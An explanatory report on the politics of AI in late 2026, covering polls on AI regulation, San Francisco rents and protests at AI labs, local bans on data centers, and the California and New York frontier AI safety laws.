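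Support for AI rules is just as strong in the rest of the country. In a national Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of respondents wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. By October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to The Mining Journal's *AP-NORC poll* (2026). The vast majority wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, and these worries crossed party lines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people want to slow AI rather than stop it.

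Most Californians want AI laws. These supporters mostly live far from San Francisco and have never competed with AI employees for a home, so factors other than living near AI wealth can explain their support.

Concern about jobs is also national. In March 2026 the pollster Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 American adults, and 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, according to Newcomer's *US public opinion is shifting hard* (2026). Both figures are higher than the 63% in Emerson's California poll, but Emerson asked about people's own industries, and people are often more optimistic about their own jobs than about other people's.

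In June 2025, half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI. A majority of Californians told TechEquity much the same, but this doesn't show that Californians are more worried than Americans overall, because Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, which 38% chose.

TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025) found that Californians' views of AI differed most by gender. Men, especially those with more education, were more excited about AI, while women were more concerned, particularly those who were unemployed and over 50. If people disliked AI mainly because of its effect on local housing, one might expect larger differences between renters and homeowners, or between regions.

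### Too few San Franciscans to measure

Statewide polls can't show much about San Francisco because it has only about 2% of California's population. A poll of 500 Californians, such as Sektnan's, would typically include about 10 San Franciscans. *Californians and Their Government* (Baldassare, Bonner and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey by the Public Policy Institute of California, questioned 1,707 adults, of whom about 36 would live in San Francisco if it sampled every county in proportion to its population. The margin of error for those 36 would be about 16 points, compared with 3.2 for the whole sample.

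Polling only the city helps, but comparing groups within it is still hard. DHM Research's *California Pulse Survey* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for 500 people, 5.7 for 300 and 6.9 for 200. If a pollster surveyed 300 San Francisco renters and 200 homeowners about AI companies, the margin for the difference between the groups would be the square root of (5.7² + 6.9²), or about 9 points. If 60% of renters and 53% of owners blamed AI companies for high rents, that 7-point gap could still be due to chance.

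Even large surveys can record weak opinions. Someone may answer a question about AI companies and never think about it again, let alone vote on it. In 2024, three-quarters of voters in the region said that tech companies had too much power, but in June 2026, 54% of those who voted in San Francisco rejected a higher tax on large companies. The two groups weren't the same people, and some voters probably distrusted the companies but feared losing their jobs more.

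In open-ended interviews, the Bay Area radio station KALW asked people how they felt about encountering AI. They talked about work, the information they saw online and their everyday lives (Cao, 2026, *Question of the Bay*). Rent isn't among those topics, but people asked about encountering AI are likely to think about the technology rather than housing, and a reporter's handful of interviews can't represent a region of more than seven million people.

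### What experiments show about housing and inequality

Unlike an ordinary poll, a survey experiment can show what causes a difference in opinion, because researchers randomly vary what people see or hear before they answer.

In a 2018 study of opposition to new housing, the political scientist Michael Hankinson used a national survey to ask more than 3,000 people to choose between proposed buildings whose features varied at random, including their distance from the person's home. Homeowners tended to reject buildings near them. Renters usually didn't, except in expensive cities, where they opposed nearby building about as strongly as homeowners did. Hankinson also surveyed 1,660 voters leaving the polls in San Francisco's 2015 election and found that renters supported a large increase in housing across the city but not in their own neighbourhoods.

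Hankinson attributes this to renters in expensive cities fearing that a new building will attract richer people and raise nearby rents. Pennington's study of San Francisco found that new buildings lower nearby rents, but tenants act on what they believe. If the AI boom makes them more anxious about rent, they may fight a nearby apartment building instead of the company whose employees will live in it. The city would then build fewer homes, and rents would rise further.

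The experiment doesn't quite prove that high rents cause this opposition. Hankinson randomly varied the distance to each building but couldn't randomly assign people to expensive cities, and renters in San Francisco differ from renters in Houston in many ways besides rent.

Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija asked people in American cities and suburbs to imagine a sudden 10% increase in their region's housing. Only 30% to 40% thought it would lower prices and rents. Most people understood how extra supply affects other goods, so the doubt seems to be specific to housing. People with this doubt may blame high rents on something else, such as greedy landlords and developers, and they could come to blame AI companies too.

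In the closest experiment on visible wealth, Melissa Sands and Daniel de Kadt (2020) parked an expensive car at randomly chosen times near people collecting signatures in poor South African neighbourhoods. Passers-by were more willing to sign a petition for higher taxes on the rich when the car was there. San Francisco tenants might react the same way to a neighbour's new Porsche. However, inequality in South Africa has a very different history, and signing a petition takes less commitment than voting or campaigning.

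No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI wealth affects what people think about AI rules. Researchers could fairly easily run one by telling a random half of their respondents how much Anthropic's employees made from the IPO, then asking everyone about taxes, housing and mandatory safety tests. If the information raised support for taxes but not for safety tests, local anger at AI wealth would be unlikely to lead to rules on how companies build AI.

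### What protesters ask for

People who protest outside San Francisco's AI companies are mostly worried about the technology. In February 2025, police arrested members of the group Stop AI for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September, an activist went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, asking the company to stop developing more powerful AI. In March 2026, a few dozen people protested at OpenAI against its agreement to supply the US military.

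The crowds grew in July, when hundreds of people met at OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). In October, protesters outside OpenAI called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to pass more thoughtful regulation (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). A freeze goes further than most Americans want, judging by the CBS News poll.

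More than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its IPO, and police arrested four of them for blocking the entrance. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026), the protesters warned of threats to human existence and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. They focused on these risks even though the IPO was an obvious occasion to protest about wealth. The crowd included AI researchers as well as community members, according to Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026).

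Rent was not among the main demands at either of the autumn protests. Some protesters may well have been angry about it, but they had come to talk about AI risk. San Francisco's housing market also can't explain why people protested in other cities. KQED's *Four Arrested in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) describes a matching protest in New York on the same day, and October's rally was part of a nationwide one.

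Olson's theory predicts that people worried about AI safety would be the hardest to organise, yet they are the ones who keep turning up to protest. Moral conviction may explain some of this. Getting a few hundred committed people to a march is also easier than winning a citywide election, and San Francisco's tenant groups may prefer to spend their time at City Hall.

Anger at tech wealth has been more prominent in protests against Elon Musk. In 2025, demonstrators gathered outside Tesla's engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, and the local group Indivisible Palo Alto Plus has organised "Billionaire Takedown" events. A member told The Almanac that "tech oligarchs are amassing wealth and power." These protesters mainly objected to Musk's part in cutting the federal workforce and to billionaires' influence on democracy, so their demands weren't about rents or AI safety either.

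A very small number of people have threatened or used violence. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a reported threat from a man formerly involved with Stop AI. The group is committed to nonviolence and had cut ties with him. In April 2026, police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Both men were reportedly motivated by the dangers of AI, not housing.

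The clearest case of residents opposing AI because of housing is in West Oakland, across the bay. Residents there want to stop two reported projects in "physical AI" (AI that operates robots and other machines). They say the projects could displace residents and raise living costs, according to KQED's *Fight Against AI in Oakland Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). Their campaign resembles the Mission District's fight against dot-com offices more than the marches on OpenAI, because they are trying to keep particular projects out of their neighbourhood.

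## Opposition in the communities that host data centers

Most people who oppose a data center want their local government to refuse one particular development, as do the West Oakland residents fighting two "physical AI" projects. Opponents of data centers have been far more successful than the San Franciscans who tried to tax the industry. On 3 November 2026, the side that wanted tighter limits on data centers won 40 of 41 local votes.

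### What the neighbours object to

Voters who backed the limits were worried about electricity costs, local control and land use, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over pollution.

A data center can raise other people's electricity bills by competing for the power that existing plants produce, which raises the wholesale price. It may also need new power lines and substations, and the utility spreads their cost over all its customers unless state regulators assign it to the data center. In the grid that covers all or part of 13 states from Virginia to Illinois, the independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of reserving power plants for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers.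 Estimates of how much data centers raise wholesale power costs range from 6% to 29%, according to a June 2026 article in Fortune. If wholesale power made up half of a household's bill, the bill would rise by about 3% to 15%.

New demand can also lower bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because utilities spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. This effect ends when the grid runs out of spare capacity and utilities have to build more. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, concluded in 2024 that data centers had been paying their share of costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. AI companies have since promised to cover more of these costs, and a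 Pennsylvania bill described by S&P Global (2026) would put data centers of 25 megawatts or more in a separate customer class with its own rates.

Whether a data center's water use is a problem depends on its cooling system and location. Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. Closed-loop systems reuse the same water but generally need more electricity. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more. Heavy use is a bigger problem in a dry county or one with a small water system.

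Cooling fans hum constantly, and diesel generators add to the noise during tests and power cuts. The noise can be miserable for people in the nearest houses and inaudible a mile away, so a national average would be of little use even if someone had measured it. The loss of land is easier to see. Guckes and Bell (2026), economists at ConstructConnect, find in *Data Center Report* that the average data center has more than doubled in size since 2022. A proposal in Lysander, New York, would put 300 megawatts of computing on 120 acres. More than 350 residents attended a town board meeting about it in May 2026, and the board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

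The complaint about jobs is well supported. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. Construction can employ 1,500 at its peak. Many states also exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment. Because owners replace servers every few years, the exemption keeps costing the state money after the building opens. Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million in the 2023 budget year. A town that also waives property tax gives up its main benefit from the data center.

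### Chandler, Wilmington and Saline Township

In December 2025 the city council of Chandler, Arizona, blocked an AI data center of about 420,000 square feet by voting 7 to 0 against the rezoning its developer needed. Residents had complained for years about the hum from one of the city's existing data centers, and in 2022 the city had adopted rules on data center noise. Former US senator Kyrsten Sinema lobbied for the new project, telling the city that the federal government would soon override local rules and that Chandler should approve the project while it could still set terms.

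In November 2026, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four measures to rezone land from residential to industrial use, which would have allowed data centers on those sites (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Wilmington is not a rich town, and it lost thousands of jobs when the delivery company DHL closed its air hub there in 2009. In Janesville, Wisconsin, where a General Motors factory closed at about the same time, residents voted to require voter approval for any development on the factory site that costs more than $450 million.

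Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, accepted a data center it had first rejected. In September 2025 its board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning farmland for the project. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land, and the township settled within weeks. Under the settlement, the developer could build but had to limit noise, use a closed-loop cooling system, and pay about $14 million toward fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. OpenAI and Oracle then announced that the 1.4-gigawatt site, which would use as much power as a large city, would be part of Stargate, their joint data center program.

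The settlement covered noise, water and some of the loss of farmland, but it couldn't cover electricity bills because the state regulates those. Other developers have noticed that suing can work, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that more of them are suing.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three organisations publish the most quoted counts. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives 75, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 for the second quarter, the latest figure. Heatmap Pro, the research service of a climate news site, counts only cancellations. Its figures appear in Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) and, for the year to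 September, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The third organisation is Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) summarises its third-quarter count.

| Publisher | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
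| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–March | Cancelled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Cancelled | – | about $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Data center cancellations have clearly increased. Heatmap Pro counted two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo (2026). Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The trackers disagree on the totals, even for the same months. Heatmap's count for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and Data Center Watch's count for the first quarter is three times Heatmap's, mostly because Data Center Watch includes delays.

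Some published totals are wrong. In *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, Johnson (2026) values all the projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million. That can't be right if projects worth $64 billion stopped in a single quarter, and Johnson probably meant $271 billion.

Project Jarvis, a campus proposed for old farmland near Port St. Lucie, Florida, shows how a project comes to be counted. The developers planned up to 1 gigawatt of capacity and up to $13.5 billion of investment. They offered to supply their own water and to set the 60-foot buildings far enough back that drivers wouldn't see them. They still lost a planning board vote in October 2025 and withdrew their application the following February, after Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed AI regulation. Heatmap's researchers, who survey officials, regulatory filings and local news, recorded the project as cancelled after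 local opposition. It accounts for almost a third of the $41.7 billion they counted for the quarter.

Deciding why a project was withdrawn often takes judgement. Jarvis had lost a vote, but the developers may also have feared the state's new rules. In Relae's count for the third quarter of 2026, local governments formally denied seven projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

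Heatmap considers its $260 billion total for the year an undercount, since only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment. But the total is more likely too high as a measure of what opposition has cost the industry. A disclosed figure such as "up to $13.5 billion" is what a developer hopes to spend over many years, much of it on chips that can go into another building. Developers often pursue several sites when they need only one, some projects would have failed anyway for lack of power or customers, and delayed projects may still open.

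As many as half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late, according to a Sightline Climate report covered in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The report attributes the delays to power and equipment shortages as well as opposition. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, dismisses such claims as based on announcements taken at face value.

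### Moratoriums

Counts of local moratoriums differ even more. A Bipartisan Policy Center report cited by S&P Global found 54 in late July 2026. The National League of Cities found 76 places that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) reported more than 300 in June, most of them from 2026. By October the number was nearly 500, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Growth can't explain why a July count is so much lower than a June one, so the smaller lists must omit many towns or use narrower definitions.

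Opposition has spread to California. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counts at least 26 local resolutions, moratoriums or bans passed or proposed between June and October.

Many of these measures have no immediate effect because no one has applied to build. Independence County, Arkansas, citing its limited water supply, adopted a moratorium through 2031 although it had received no specific proposal, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighbouring town. Other places use the pause to write rules or bargain for benefits. After the midterms, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 to give officials more time to consider regulations (Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

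States can block far more data center construction than towns can. New York has a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas* (Gaus, 2026) describes how Texas temporarily halted new grid connections for data centers in August 2026 while it audited large projects. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project already under way, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

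### The votes of November 2026

Bonatesta sorts the 41 local measures by what they would have done.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ban | 5 | All passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Both passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Both passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
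| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Both passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | All failed |
| Rezoning or permission for data centers | 5 | All failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Extra review of developments | 1 | Failed |

The last row shows the industry's only win, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for developments that included data centers. Applied Digital was already building a $3 billion campus there.

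The side favoring restrictions won 46 of 47 votes on data centers in 2026. In December, Clarksville, Arkansas, will vote on bonds for two data center projects, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban.

The places that voted on these 41 measures aren't a random sample of America. About half of the measures were in Ohio, where residents can petition for a vote fairly easily, and people mostly petition where they are already angry. Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. But this selection bias can't easily explain why all seven non-binding statements of support failed, since someone presumably thought they could pass.

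Polls also show widespread opposition. In a late 2025 Ipsos poll, nearly half of Americans said they didn't want a new data center near them, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. TechRadar reported a more recent poll in which 59% opposed a local AI data center, and Fortune reported another in which seven in ten did. Opposition has probably grown, though differences in the polls' wording could account for part of the increase.

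Most opponents of data centers in the communities that host them aren't voting about AI safety or San Francisco's millionaires. Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently determines election results.

### Why they win more often than San Franciscans

The main difference is what each group had to do to win. San Francisco's unions needed a citywide majority to create a new tax, against a $5.8 million campaign, while Chandler's residents needed four of seven council members to leave the zoning as it was. A developer often has to win every vote (the planning board, the council, perhaps a referendum), while opponents may need to win only one. *Bans and Moratoriums*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that towns and counties have considerable authority over these approvals.

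Opponents also come from both parties. At a Wisconsin town hall, the comedian Charlie Berens called data centers "the most bipartisan issue since beer", according to a May article in Fortune (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wants a national moratorium. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked one company to give up about $4.5 million in tax incentives on a $136 million expansion. MultiState, which tracks legislation, lists local moratoriums in places including New Orleans and Chandler. Conservatives and progressives can both object to a nearby power line, while a San Francisco tax on executives divides them in the usual way.

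Few local people lose anything when a data center project fails. In San Francisco, thousands of residents work for AI companies or sell things to people who do, so they fear a company's threat to leave. A cancelled data center would have brought perhaps 50 permanent jobs and some construction work, but no one holds those jobs yet. The landowner may be the only neighbour who loses a lot of money. The people nearest the site also organise easily, as Olson's theory predicts.

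Peterson's theory fits less well. He expected local officials to court anything that brings in more tax than it costs in services, and a data center can be close to ideal by that standard because it adds little demand for services such as schools. As he would predict, Loudoun County, Virginia, welcomed data centers for years. JLARC found that they supplied 31% of the county's revenue, and the county cut its property tax rate for homeowners. For most of that time, developers could build in much of the county without a public vote, so opponents had no permit to contest.

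But in March 2025 Loudoun ended automatic approval and began requiring a public review of each new data center. Tax revenue seems to make data centers more acceptable for a while, especially when it visibly lowers other people's taxes, but a county that already has the money may decide it has enough data centers. In places that have waived the tax, officials have little to offer residents. That may be why Perry, Ohio, voted to require financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax incentives.

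Opponents still lose often. Heatmap estimates that only about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled, and many data centers never meet organised opposition.

### Whether refusals reduce computing power or move it

The construction figures show no sign of a national slowdown. Spending on data center construction reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $72.5 billion in all of 2025, according to Guckes and Bell. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also said that cancellations were real but "not the whole story". But most of these projects won approval a year or more ago, so the figures can't show the effect of refusals in 2026.

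Some projects have moved. In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center that had planned to use the city's water. The developer switched to air cooling and continued under the county's rules. Nationally, most bans are in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). The bans aren't the only reason for the shift to rural areas, since land there is cheaper and may be closer to spare power.

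Some data center projects may be moving abroad. North America's share of the power capacity proposed for giant data centers fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to the Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. If the worldwide rate of proposed capacity was unchanged, North America's rate fell by about a fifth. Local opposition could have contributed, but so could foreign governments that want data centers of their own.

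Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives the lowest estimate of lost capacity. It estimates that the bans have held up 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. The estimate excludes projects that officials refused individually, and it predates the autumn's votes.

Heatmap's cancellation figures allow a rough check. In the first quarter, $41.7 billion of cancelled projects represented 3.5 gigawatts. At the same ratio, the $260 billion cancelled by the end of September would be about 22 gigawatts. If a third of that would have been built, and developers replace two-thirds of the loss at other sites, the net loss would be about 2.4 gigawatts, spread over several years. Both fractions are guesses. That loss is again around 6% of what the industry expects to add in 2027 alone. If developers could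 replace none of it, the loss would be about 7 gigawatts.

Local refusals have probably moved more computing power than they have prevented, and the delay to any frontier lab has been small. Shortages matter more for now. In the spring, the credit rating agency Moody's considered a lack of chips a tighter limit than local opposition, according to Fortune. But moving gets harder as more places refuse. A developer turned away by one town can try the next, unless that town has already adopted a moratorium in response to its neighbour's experience. Space is also scarce, with only 1.4% of capacity in the main US markets vacant in mid-2026. Statewide limits like those in New York and Texas are more likely to slow the labs than many more town bans, since a developer can't avoid them by moving to the next county.

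## How politics in AI hubs has shaped state and federal AI law

Towns can block data centers on their farmland but can't regulate how frontier labs test their models. Since 2025, California law has explicitly barred cities and counties from making their own rules on how labs manage catastrophic risks, so San Franciscans who want such rules must get them from the state legislature or Congress.

A lab's location may give the state more legal power over the company, and it may give nearby residents a reason to want that power used. Texas regulates oil wells because it has a lot of oil, and its rules aren't usually taken as a sign that Texans resent oil money. California could likewise have passed AI laws because the companies are there. Better evidence of local backlash would be complaints about rents or wealth in the arguments for a bill, or tenant groups among its supporters.

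### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco in the state senate, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models more powerful than any that then existed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June version of the bill would have covered models trained with about ten times as much computing power as the largest models of the day, if that computing power cost more than $100 million.

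Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer would not have been allowed to release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations.

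The bill changed a lot in the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a March version that required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A later version exempted models that developers had judged safe in advance. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, pointed out that nobody can test a model before training it. The Assembly committee agreed but removed the exemption altogether, so every model above the threshold would need a risk assessment, which the Chamber did not want. In August the Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and asked for a national approach.

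By June, 39 organisations had registered support for the bill and 19 had registered opposition. The supporters included AI safety research groups, several of them in Berkeley and Oakland, along with start-ups, student groups and the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), but no tenant or housing groups. Another part of the SEIU later proposed the 2026 billionaire tax. One of the bill's three sponsors was an offshoot of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against concentrated corporate power.

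The arguments in the 36-page Assembly analysis are about safety, innovation and the cost of compliance. Nobody in it argues that AI companies or their staff have made California more expensive. Housing comes up twice, in passages quoted from other documents, and both concern AI systems that might be used to watch people at home or decide who gets a home. Inequality appears in an open letter in which current and former AI company employees list it among the technology's risks, and in a set of 2017 principles under which prosperity from AI should be broadly shared.

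The AI boom's effect on rents is also unlikely to have led to SB 1047, since San Francisco rents were still well below their pre-pandemic peak in August 2024. Many residents already blamed the tech industry for high housing costs, but the bill's supporters didn't appeal to that resentment.

Living near the labs may also have influenced Senator Scott Wiener, who has said that he became interested in AI risk through conversations with people in San Francisco's AI community. According to a press release from his office, tech workers were even more likely than other people to support SB 1047. Wiener wrote the bill, so his office had a reason to emphasize that support. But more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, who were among the people with the most to gain from the industry's growth, also signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill.

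San Francisco's political leaders were less keen, as Peterson's theory would predict. Mayor London Breed and Nancy Pelosi, then the city's member of Congress, opposed the bill. Pelosi was among critics who said it would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, but after winning some amendments, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

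Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected on technical grounds that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress.

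In the message, Newsom notes that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and says he takes seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry." He warns against "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public but doesn't say that any of the companies would leave. The number of companies is also a poor measure of what the bill would have cost, since most AI companies never train a model from scratch at anything near the scale the bill covered.

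### SB 53, the bill he signed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) repeats the figure of 32 out of 50 companies, this time in support of regulation. It adds that more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups went to the Bay Area in 2024. The announcement treats this concentration of AI money as a reason for pride and doesn't mention the high rents that may come with it.

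The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above the same computing threshold. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

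But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) stresses that the bill doesn't prescribe what the safety plans must contain. A lab that publishes a weak plan and follows it has mostly complied. The state can punish a lab for breaking its promises or misleading the public, but SB 53 doesn't let the state block a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have.

According to the committee, lawmakers tried to reduce opposition to the bill by dropping outside audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. At its 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes. Olson's theory would predict concessions on technical details like these.

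The ban on local rules was another concession. It is narrow and leaves the city's other powers alone, but it prevents the Board of Supervisors from requiring OpenAI to run an extra safety test, even if angry tenants were to win every seat.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as a danger of more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, but it doesn't count shareholders' losses when share prices fall. An AI disaster that halved Anthropic's market value and harmed nothing else would therefore fall outside the definition.

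AI safety groups, labour unions, civil society organisations and Anthropic supported SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. News reports differed on how strongly the industry objected. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes a law written with the companies in mind, while GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the biggest companies spent millions trying to stop it. Both can be right, since a company may find a law easy to comply with and still fear that it will lead to stricter ones.

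The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists a 37 to 0 state senate vote for an early version of the bill and a preliminary Assembly vote of 45 to 7 for the final one. SB 1047 had passed the senate 32 to 1. Most of those legislators represent places far from any frontier lab, where AI engineers have displaced few tenants. The bills' author came from San Francisco, but that city's grievances can't explain votes from Fresno and San Diego.

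### New York's version

New York passed a similar law, though it has much less of the AI industry. California had 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024 and New York had 5.8%, according to the California governor's announcement of SB 53. No leading frontier lab has its headquarters in New York, though several have offices there.

Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat with a degree in computer science, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn. The bill passed both houses by wide margins in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators brought it closer to California's law. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, wrote that Hochul "guts the RAISE Act".

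| | SB 1047, as of June 2024 | SB 53, as signed | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as agreed with Hochul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main test of who is covered | More than $100 million to train a model | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million spent on training | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Yes, with outside audits | Yes, published | Yes, published | Yes, published |
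| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of development cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Replaced by the later version | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The RAISE Act covers the same kinds of disaster as Wiener's bills, such as AI-assisted weapons and crimes that a model commits on its own. It doesn't address rents, taxes or employees' shares. New Yorkers had reasons to be angry about rent long before the AI boom, and Manhattan's fortunes come mostly from finance. New York has a much smaller AI industry than California but passed nearly the same law, which suggests that local AI wealth isn't necessary for such a law.

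California's law still influenced New York's. Hochul used it as a model to weaken a stricter bill, and could point out that the largest AI companies were already preparing to follow it. If the hub state passes the first law, other states may treat it as the limit on what they can require.

### What else could explain the laws

People worried about catastrophic risk wrote and promoted all three bills, and their organisations sponsored the legislation in California. Concern about AI safety therefore explains the bills much better than anger at AI wealth does. But it doesn't explain every provision, since SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers, which reflects a worry that a few companies control too much of the technology.

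Other laws came from fear for children. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that Newsom signed or vetoed more than a dozen other AI bills that autumn, including bills on companion chatbots, automated decisions and deepfakes. The chatbot law followed the suicides of teenagers who had confided in AI systems. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The law's author, Steve Padilla, represents a district on the Mexican border, about 500 miles from San Francisco.

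Fears about jobs have had less influence on California law. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or fire workers. The polls show widespread worry about jobs, but this worry is harder to turn into a law that business will accept.

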